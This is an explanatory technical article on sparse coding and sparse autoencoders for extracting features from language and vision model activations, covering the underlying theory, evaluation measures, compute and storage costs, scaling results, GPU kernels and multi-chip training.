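# Sparse coding algorithms for extracting features from very large language and vision models

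## What is sparse coding of a model's activations?

Sparse coding is a family of methods that represent each item in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large collection learned from the same data. Neuroscientists introduced it in the 1990s to describe natural images. Researchers now apply it to the activations of language and vision models, the numbers these models compute internally, because activations are hard to interpret directly and sparse coding doesn't require researchers to specify in advance what to look for. A large model may need a collection of millions of vectors, which requires a lot of computation. Most researchers use methods that need less computation, but these do not always find the right vectors.

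### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 768 entries. Vision transformers do the same for patches of an image. CLIP ViT-B/16, an OpenAI model that links images to captions, divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 squares and adds one vector for the whole image, so each layer produces 197 activations per image. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses all 197. With 197 activations per image, one layer produces about 250 million activations in a single pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

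Reading an activation one entry at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single neuron in a small language model (a neuron is one entry of a layer's activation) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers look for meaningful directions in a model's activation space. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction in that space. In a linear representation, the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The strengths themselves can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the input words or pixels.

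This linearity is an assumption, and the evidence for it is decent but patchy. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a vision transformer. They added its representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its representation of a picture with both. Across ten such examples, a small sample, the effect was statistically clear in the model's activations and absent in the raw pixels. Some properties also seem poorly suited to a linear representation. An object's pose, for instance, returns to its starting point after a full turn, which a position moving along a straight line cannot do. Klindt and colleagues accept that linearity may hold only approximately in such cases.

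### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. In *superposition*, a model uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. Overlap causes *interference*, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps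 with it. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so they cause little interference.

How much interference matters depends on the decoder used to read the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition as requiring both overlapping feature directions and a decoder, from a specified class, that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Its simplest case has two sparse features in a single dimension. For example, the first feature could raise the value along that dimension and the second could lower it. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

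Sparse coding is the approach one would take if superposition occurred in large models, but that remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy networks.

### One equation, two problems

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries. The model behind everything that follows is

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}.$$

The *dictionary* $D$ is a table of $m$ unit-length vectors, called *atoms*, where $m$ is larger than $d$. The *code* $z$ lists how much of each atom the activation contains. It has $m$ entries, called *latents*, only about $k$ of which are nonzero. In one typical configuration, Choi and colleagues set $d = 768$, $m = 12{,}288$ and $k$ around 128. A latent need not correspond to any feature of the model, and the main dispute is over whether it does.

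With 768 equations and 12,288 unknowns, infinitely many codes reproduce $x$ exactly. Requiring sparsity narrows them down, and compressed-sensing theory gives conditions under which only the right one remains.

There are two problems here. *Sparse inference* takes the dictionary as given and looks for the code of one activation:

$$\min_z \; \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the code's entries. It stands in for a count of the nonzero entries, which is much harder to minimise, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. *Dictionary learning* takes the codes of many activations as given and looks for the atoms:

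$$\min_D \; \sum_i \|x_i - Dz_i\|_2^2 \quad \text{with every atom of length 1.}$$

Without the condition on length, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would cut the penalty in half and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Neither the codes nor the dictionary is known at the start, so classical algorithms alternate between inferring codes with the current dictionary and updating the dictionary with those codes.

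### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces the inner optimisation with a small neural network. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

the decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

and training adjusts all the weights together to minimise

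$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and the two $b$ vectors are biases, which are learned constant offsets. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the encoder matrix the transpose of the decoder matrix. This halves the memory needed for the two matrices and reflects an expectation that the same direction can be used to detect a feature and to write it.

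SAEs differ mostly in the rule that makes the code sparse. ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on an L1 penalty for further sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, without a penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to GPT-4. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch of activations, so $k$ is the average number of active latents per input, and a complicated input can have more than a simple one. JumpReLU leaves a latent unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and sets it to zero otherwise.

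### Amortised and per-sample inference

An SAE learns an encoder during training and then uses it to code any activation in a single pass, which is called *amortised* inference. *Per-sample* inference instead solves the minimisation separately for each activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies the difference in quality between the two, called the *amortisation gap*. One can also combine the two by training an SAE, keeping its dictionary, discarding the encoder and optimising the codes directly.

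A two-dimensional example shows where the gap comes from. The dictionary has three atoms, $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $x = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation equals the third atom, so the best code is $(0, 0, 1)$.

A plain encoder with tied weights and no thresholds takes the inner product of $x$ with each atom and gets 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so all three latents become active. The reconstruction is $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 + 1.0\,a_3 = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice $x$ because $a_3$ contributes $x$ once and the two atoms that overlap with it together contribute $x$ again.

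Per-sample inference avoids the double counting. The code $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ also reproduces $x$ exactly, but its L1 norm is 1.4, compared with 1.0 for $(0, 0, 1)$, so the penalty favors $(0, 0, 1)$. A greedy solver reaches the same code faster. It selects the atom with the largest inner product with $x$, subtracts that atom's contribution, and stops because the residual is zero. The penalty also causes the shrinkage just described. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the minimum is at $(0, 0, 0.9)$.

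Thresholds only partly fix the one-pass encoder. Subtracting 0.8 from each inner product before the ReLU leaves only the third latent active. But doubling the activation to $(1.2, 1.6)$ raises the inner products to 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so all three latents are active again, and halving the original activation leaves none active. Untying the encoder does not help either. Since $a_3 = 0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$, any linear score that is positive on $a_3$ must also be positive on $a_1$ or $a_2$, and a large enough amount of that other atom will push the third latent over any fixed threshold. TopK with $k = 1$ gets this example right at every scale because it compares the latents with one another. But when several overlapping atoms are active together, their combined interference can lift a wrong atom into the top $k$.

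The problem extends beyond three atoms in a plane. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proves that, for almost every dictionary, no encoder can compute the exact probability that a feature is active by applying a nonlinearity to one fixed projection of the input. When atoms overlap, the evidence for one depends on which others are present, and a fixed projection cannot account for this. The size of the resulting error in practice is a separate, empirical question.

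### How to measure the result

Two of the standard measures need only the activations and the SAE. *L0* is the average number of active latents per activation. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|_2^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

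A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. Some papers report $R^2$, which is 1 − FVU. Researchers usually quote FVU together with L0, the average number of active latents per input, because allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier. Good values on both do not show that the latents are features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct perfectly by spreading its atoms densely over the space, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

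The other two measures compare a result with a reference. Both require matching first, because the order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Decoder cosine similarity* (DCS) is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the average correlation, over many inputs, between paired latents. A perfect score on either is 1. DCS can be high while MCC is low, because an encoder can produce poor codes even when the dictionary closely matches the reference.

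In synthetic data, the experimenter chose the atoms and codes, so researchers can check the learned ones against them. For a real model, no true atoms and codes are known, so researchers compare two training runs that differ only in their random seed. Choi and colleagues tested on synthetic data how well agreement between runs tracks recovery of the truth, and found correlations of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. These results are encouraging, but the synthetic activations were sparse sums of atoms. If a real model's activations are not, two runs could in principle agree on the same wrong answer.

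### From image patches to language models

Sparse coding began in 1996, when Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from patches of natural photographs. Its atoms looked like small oriented edges, similar to those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. By the mid-2010s others were applying sparse coding to word vectors. In a 2015 study summarised by Klindt and colleagues, people asked to spot the odd word out of a group succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from the raw vectors and 71% when they came from the sparse ones. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer, learning a single dictionary for all layers of the language model BERT. Two years later Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. The SAE latents scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than individual neurons or the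 components from standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. A month later Bricken and colleagues published SAE dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons.

Classical sparse coding already had decades of theory and software behind it, and Bricken and colleagues tried several of the older methods. They chose SAEs partly because SAEs could easily be trained on the 8 billion activations they wanted to use. Makhzani and Frey had made the same case for their autoencoder a decade earlier, arguing that both steps of classical sparse coding, inference and dictionary updates, were too slow for large problems.

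The other reason was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong". An optimiser that runs for many steps could extract features from an activation that the model itself cannot, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles the model's own layers and so should have roughly the same power. This worry is reasonable, but it supports the SAE less firmly than the argument from scale does. A model usually has many layers after the one under study, so it can process an activation in more than one step. A weak encoder can also miss or distort features that the model does use.

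## Why does it cost so much on very large models?

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because one pass through an encoder takes little compute. On the largest models even that pass takes a lot, because the compute required is proportional to both the activation dimension *d* and the number of atoms *m*. Training repeats the pass for billions of tokens, and most projects repeat the training for several sparsity levels and many layers.

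### The bill for one dictionary

This example uses a dictionary with $m = 2^{24}$ atoms (about 16.8 million) trained on 40 billion tokens, roughly the width and token count Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. The *d* of GPT-4 and other closed models is not public, so the example uses *d* = 4,096, the dimension of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters. The computing resources the dictionary needs are proportional to *d*, so tripling *d* would triple them.

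| Item | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on disk, two bytes a number | 2 × *d* × tokens | 330 TB |
| Parameters in each weight matrix | *d* × *m* | 69 billion |
| Memory for weights, gradients and optimiser | 16 bytes × 2 × *d* × *m* | 2.2 TB |
| Encoder pass, one token | 2 × *d* × *m* | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Encoder pass, all tokens | 2 × *d* × *m* × tokens | 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Running the 8-billion-parameter model, all tokens | 2 × parameters × tokens | 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

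The encoder compares the activation with every atom, and each comparison takes about *d* multiplications and *d* additions. If *k* is 128, TopK keeps only 128 of the 16.8 million results, but the encoder must compute them all before TopK can select the largest. In training, a plain implementation performs six matrix multiplications of this size per token, counting the decoder and the gradients, for a total of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP over the training run. Sparse kernels can skip most of the work in five of these, but not in the encoder's forward pass. Iterative solvers usually require even more computation because they repeat multiplications of similar size for each activation.

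The dictionary in this example has 137 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Qwen3-8B, and one encoder pass takes almost nine times as much computation as running the model on the same token. With a narrow dictionary of 16,384 atoms, the encoder pass takes about 1.3 × 10⁸ FLOP, and running the model takes roughly 120 times as much. The encoder pass and the model take equal computation at about 2 million atoms. Collecting activations takes somewhat less computation than running the whole model, because the model can stop at the layer under study. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through.

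Training also needs a lot of memory. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. The weights, their gradients and these averages take 2.2 TB at four bytes per number, which would fill 28 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each before any data is loaded. The encoder's raw scores take even more. Gao and colleagues trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, and one score per token per atom comes to 2.2 trillion numbers, or 4.4 TB at two bytes each. They found that these scores accounted for much of the memory, and they split their largest SAE 512 ways.

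### Storing and shuffling activations

Training the SAE while the model runs avoids storing activations, but every new SAE then requires running the model again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored the activations for *Gemma Scope*, a project that trained SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They would generate activations during training if disk space or reading speed were limited, or if they knew the exact training settings in advance.

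Activations take a lot of storage even for medium-sized models. At four bytes a number, the activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take about 100 TiB (a tebibyte is 10% more than a terabyte). All sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models together take about 17 PiB, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announces a successor for the Gemma 3 models and reports about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much. In the worked example, storing all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B at two bytes a number would take about 12 petabytes.

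The order of the data matters too. Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and tend to have related activations, so a batch read in the original order would be less varied than a shuffled batch of the same size. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a complete shuffle would not help much more, but did not check this systematically.

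Disks also have to be fast. An SAE has only two weight matrices, so a training step is short. For an SAE with 131,072 atoms, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required reading more than 1 GiB per second, and training several at once multiplied the demand. Lieberum and colleagues therefore placed shared servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server read a portion of the data into a buffer shared by all the jobs for one site and layer. Jobs that fell behind could get the batches they had missed when the server looped through the data again.

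### Repeating the work for every sparsity and layer

With an L1 or L0 penalty, researchers choose the penalty's strength but learn the resulting sparsity only by training, so they usually train several SAEs with different strengths. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 Small, a model with only 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and four learning rates, with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens per run. If they ran every combination, the baselines alone processed about a trillion activations. They tuned learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to the large ones, where a similar sweep would have taken far more compute.

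TopK lets researchers set the number of active latents directly. JumpReLU SAEs can allow similar control. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalised the squared distance between the number of active latents and a chosen target. Researchers still have to choose the number with either method, so releases usually include SAEs at several sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs, which covered more than 400 combinations of model, site, layer and width.

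Covering more layers multiplies the computation again, because each layer has its own activations. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer of the 2B and 9B models: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream, which is the running sum that every layer reads and adds to. The models have 26 and 42 layers, so that makes 204 places. The complete suite took more than 20% of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained 544 SAEs on the residual stream alone, with two configurations for every layer of seven models.

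A single dictionary that spans several layers does not necessarily save computation. McDougall and colleagues note that if every latent can write to many layers, the number of decoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless sparse kernels reduce it.

Small studies are affordable. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, typically uses 36 SAEs per model, covering six layers and six sparsity levels. Its setup for Qwen-2.5-7B used 150 million tokens and two A800 GPUs. At this scale, evaluating SAEs can take more compute than training them. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of a popular SAE benchmark that used about 84 H100 GPU-hours to train dictionaries and 500 to 650 to evaluate them.

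### Dead latents

Much of this computation can go to dead latents, which contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active on any of the last 10 million tokens. The encoder still computes a dead latent's score for every token, and the latent's weights and optimiser state still take up memory.

Under TopK, dead latents tend to stay dead. Only the selected latents affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives the others no gradient. A latent that is never selected doesn't improve while the others do, so it becomes less likely to be selected.

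Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in tests on GPT-2 Small when they took no countermeasures. In the worked example, that death rate would leave only about 1.7 million useful latents, and the encoder would spend nine tenths of its computation on dead ones. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, released in 2024, had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

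Gao and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from two changes. They initialised each row of the encoder in the same direction as its atom, then let the row and atom change independently. This presumably helps because a latent whose row and atom pointed in unrelated directions would detect one thing and write another, so its early contributions would mostly be errors.

They also added an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The 512 or so dead latents with the highest scores produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of this error, and training minimises

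$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 .$$

Dead latents move towards whatever the live ones are missing, and can become active once they are useful. This adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already computed their scores. With both changes, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead. That is still more than a million latents, but a far smaller share than in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. The Qwen team used the same auxiliary loss with the same weight, 1/32, and *Qwen-Scope* reports negligible numbers of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs.

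### What more width buys

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow. When they trained each SAE to the lowest error for a given compute budget, error followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest SAEs. They called this comparison "arguably unprincipled" because a wider dictionary can reconstruct activations more easily without having better latents.

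Training SAEs until the error stopped improving took a number of tokens that grew as about $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Since the computation per token is proportional to the width *m*, total computation for GPT-4 grows as about $m^{1.65}$, so doubling the width roughly triples it. The number of tokens cannot follow this trend forever, because the number of training examples per latent would approach zero. In the worked example, with *k* = 128, an average latent is still active once every 131,072 tokens, or about 300,000 times over the whole run, though latents for rare features get far fewer examples.

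For GPT-4, their fit of FVU to width and sparsity can be written as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085} .$$

Only the first term depends on the width. With *k* = 32, the formula is about $1.49\,m^{-0.163} + 0.20$. A dictionary of one million atoms leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, and one of 16.8 million leaves 30%. The second number is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. Halving the part of the error that width can remove takes about 70 times as many atoms and, because computation grows as $m^{1.65}$, more than 1,000 times as much computation.

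Allowing more active latents reduces error with much less extra compute than adding atoms. At one million atoms, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowers the predicted FVU from 36% to 28%, a bigger improvement than sixteen times as many atoms would bring, and adds nothing to the encoder's computation. But it makes the code less sparse. Gao and colleagues found that simple explanations based on token patterns fit latents less well as *k* grew, and their scaling law fails when *k* gets close to *d*.

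The constant term surprised them. One possible cause is unstructured noise in the activations, which no dictionary can compress efficiently. A control experiment that Shi and colleagues recount gives this some support. Error fell as only about $m^{-0.04}$ on random Gaussian data, compared with $m^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 Small's activations. In a 2025 paper that Shi and colleagues summarise, Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. Their fit for the FVU is $0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$, so going from 16,384 atoms to a million lowers it from 31% to 22%, and further width could remove only about three more percentage points. Both constants are extrapolations beyond the widths tested, and other ways of finding codes and dictionaries might do better. Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the extra atoms don't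 simply capture what the smaller dictionaries missed.

Within a family of models built like GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more atoms to reach the same error at the same *k*, and that adding atoms reduced their error more slowly. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent SAE, the remaining error left the model predicting text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

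Extra width can make some things worse. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs in which going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every architecture. It also increased absorption in all but one architecture. In absorption, a specific latent takes over cases that a more general latent should cover, so the general one has unexplained gaps. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than SAEs with 16,000 for the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B. They suggest that the wider SAEs break stable features into less consistent pieces, but did not test this.

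### The largest dictionaries

The table lists the widest SAEs from several large projects and the number of training tokens for each. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Model | Atoms | Tokens | Coverage at this width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million (12 million alive) | — | one middle layer | Gao and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | one layer | Gao and colleagues |
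| 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1 million | 16 billion | three layers per model | Lieberum and colleagues |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 1 million | — | four layers per model | McDougall and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 128,000 | — | every layer | *Qwen-Scope* |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 80,000 | — | every layer | *Qwen-Scope* |
| 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 65,000 | about 9 billion | three sites in every layer | He and colleagues |

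The two widest SAEs in the table date from 2024, and each was trained on a single layer of a closed model. The open releases that followed covered more models and layers rather than increasing width. Gemma Scope 2 contains more than a trillion parameters, but its widest SAEs have the same number of atoms as those of its predecessor. Lieberum and colleagues had argued that researchers need dictionaries for every layer to trace how a model computes an answer. With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between covering more layers and training wider dictionaries.

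In 2025, Anthropic came closer to the 2024 widths by training a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on an 18-layer language model. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to an SAE, but its latents predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, and each latent can contribute to the predictions for several layers.

### Vision models

Vision dictionaries can need far less compute and storage. With the dimensions that Choi and colleagues used, *d* = 768 and *m* = 12,288, the two weight matrices have about 19 million parameters in total, and encoding one activation takes about 1.9 × 10⁷ FLOP. One layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 produces 250 million activations on ImageNet, which take up about 390 GB at two bytes a number and fit on an ordinary disk. Encoding all of them once takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, around a million times less than in the language-model example.

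At this size, running CLIP's image network, which has about 86 million parameters, takes roughly nine times as much computation per image patch as running the encoder. With millions of atoms and billions of activations, the computing demands would be closer to those of language models. Collecting 40 billion activations from one layer would require about 200 million images.

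## How much can kernels and parallel training save?

Most of the multiplications in an SAE's training step involve codes that are almost entirely zero, so software that skips the zeros can cut the arithmetic by up to a factor of six. The time saved also depends on moving data in and out of GPU memory, which takes up much of each step, and on communication between GPUs when the dictionary is too big for one.

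### One training step

The table gives the FLOP per token for each of the six large matrix multiplications in a TopK SAE's training step, first when the software treats every matrix as dense and then when it works only with the *k* active latents. *B* is the number of tokens in the batch.

| Operation | What it produces | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | a score for every latent | 2*dm* | 2*dm* |
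| Decoder forward pass | the reconstruction | 2*dm* | 2*dk* |
| Latent gradient | the effect of each latent on the loss | 2*dm* | 2*dk* |
| Decoder gradient | the update to the atoms | 2*dm* | 2*dk* |
| Encoder gradient | the update to the encoder's rows | 2*dm* | 2*dk* |
| Pre-bias gradient | the update to $b_{\text{pre}}$ | 2*dm* | 2*dm*/*B* |

With 16.8 million atoms and *k* = 128, nearly all the coefficients in a dense decoder multiplication are zero, so a sparse multiplication needs to read only the 128 active atoms. The gradients are sparse too, because a token affects only the atoms and encoder rows of its 128 active latents.

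The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ needs a different trick, because its gradient passes back through the encoder matrix. Write $g_n$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores of token $n$. The encoder's contribution to the bias gradient is

$$-\sum_n W_{\text{enc}}^\top g_n = -W_{\text{enc}}^\top \sum_n g_n .$$

The left side needs one multiplication per token. The right side adds the gradients first and multiplies once for the whole batch.

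The encoder's forward pass has no such shortcut, because TopK needs every score. Dividing the dense total by the sparse total gives

$$\frac{12dm}{2dm + 8dk + 2dm/B} = \frac{6}{1 + 4k/m + 1/B},$$

which approaches 6 when *k* is tiny compared with *m* and the batch is large. This is the limit that Gao and colleagues state. Real dictionaries come very close to it. With 16,384 atoms and *k* = 128 the ratio is already 5.8, and with 16.8 million atoms it is almost exactly 6.

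Gao and colleagues wrote two main kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, for the decoder's forward pass and the gradients of both weight matrices. The other multiplies two dense matrices but computes the product only at listed positions, as the latent gradient requires. They also stored the decoder matrix transposed, so that each atom's numbers are adjacent in memory and the GPU can read them together. At their largest scales, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs. That factor exceeds the limit of 6 because their other optimisations reduced memory traffic as well as arithmetic.

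### Less arithmetic, but more waiting for memory

A dense multiplication loads each atom from memory once and uses it for many tokens, while a sparse one loads the active atoms separately for every token. The sparse multiplication therefore does far less arithmetic per number loaded, and the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a benchmark by the research group EleutherAI that shows how strong this effect is. The benchmark decoded about a million codes, each with 128 active latents, using 524,288 atoms of 2,048 dimensions. OpenAI's kernel and a similar one from Meta took 0.84 seconds. They ran at about 95% of the speed that the GPU's memory allowed, so better programming could hardly have made them faster. The dense product would need 4,096 times as much arithmetic, but a GPU that sustained 300 trillion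 operations per second would finish it in about 7.5 seconds, so the kernels would be only about nine times as fast.

Speed still depends on the choice of kernel. The same forward pass took 8.35 seconds with the general sparse format in PyTorch, the standard software library for this work, and 0.87 seconds with a more compact PyTorch format. The backward pass took 1.81 seconds with Meta's kernel and 3.62 seconds with OpenAI's. Halving the precision from 32 to 16 bits doubled the speed, as expected when memory is the bottleneck.

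Further kernel tuning seems to save little. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports an extension of OpenAI's code that computes the reconstruction error inside the decoder kernel instead of in a separate pass. For a dictionary of 65,536 atoms, this shortened a training step by about 5%, from 10.5 to 9.9 milliseconds, with no change in peak memory. The test used batches of only 64 tokens, so updating the weights probably took much of each step, and the percentage could differ at other batch sizes.

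### Splitting an SAE across chips

There are two common ways to train one SAE on several chips. In *data parallelism*, every chip has a full copy of the SAE and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, which contain 2*dm* numbers regardless of batch size. In *tensor parallelism*, each chip holds some of the latents, with their encoder rows and atoms, and processes the whole batch. Each chip produces a partial reconstruction from its own latents, and the chips sum these reconstructions, which have *d* numbers per token.

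Lieberum and colleagues used data parallelism for Gemma Scope's smallest SAEs, with 16,384 latents, and tensor parallelism for all the others. With *d* = 3,584, as in Gemma 2 9B, and 131,072 latents, the gradients that chips exchange under data parallelism contain 940 million numbers, while the reconstructions they exchange under tensor parallelism contain 15 million for a batch of 4,096 tokens. Tensor parallelism also lets each chip process more tokens for every weight it loads from its own memory. On eight TPUv3 chips, they reached about 51% of the theoretical maximum speed with SAEs of 131,072 latents.

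For the smallest SAEs, the bottleneck was transferring activations from the host computer to the chips, which can take longer than the update itself. Comparing gradients and reconstructions alone would still favour tensor parallelism, though by less than for larger SAEs. But under tensor parallelism every chip needs the whole batch, about 59 MB at four bytes a number, while data parallelism over eight chips cuts this to about 7 MB each. Lieberum and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the batch just enough to make the transfer slightly faster than the update.

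TopK complicates tensor parallelism because no single GPU can determine which latents are in the overall top *k*. Gao and colleagues had the GPUs exchange their best candidates, and limited each GPU to twice an even share of the *k* latents to keep the exchange small. They combined tensor and data parallelism, and found that large batches were very important for reducing overhead.

Two methods that are standard for large language models did not suit SAEs. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, and fully sharded data parallelism stores the weights in pieces and collects each layer's weights shortly before the layer runs. Both depend on a model having many layers, but an SAE has only two, which also leaves the GPUs little other work to do while they wait for messages.

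### Cross-layer transcoders

Sparse decoding can save much more in a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), where each latent takes the input of one layer's feed-forward block and helps predict the outputs of that block and every later one. In a 2025 paper in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic used CLTs to trace a model's computations.

Writing to every later layer requires many decoder matrices. In a model with 36 layers, latents in the first layer need 36 matrices, latents in the second need 35, and so on, for a total of 666. With *m* = 32,768 latents per layer and *d* = 4,096, the decoders have about 89 billion parameters and the encoders fewer than 5 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimiser state take about 1.5 TB. Lindsey and colleagues found that 16-bit weights work well but that Adam's running averages usually have to stay at 32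 bits. They had some success dropping one of the two averages, the momentum term, which halves the optimiser's memory. Lieberum and colleagues had already trained Gemma Scope's SAEs without momentum.

Several open libraries now train CLTs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe one that splits the latents across GPUs and supports JumpReLU. They used it to train a CLT with 65,536 latents in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, on 300 million tokens, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They believe theirs was the first open implementation to train CLTs on a model of that size. EleutherAI's library trains TopK CLTs and computes activations during training. CLT-Forge can also store them, and compressing them reduces the storage by a factor of up to 3.6 but introduces a 12.5% error in the stored activations.

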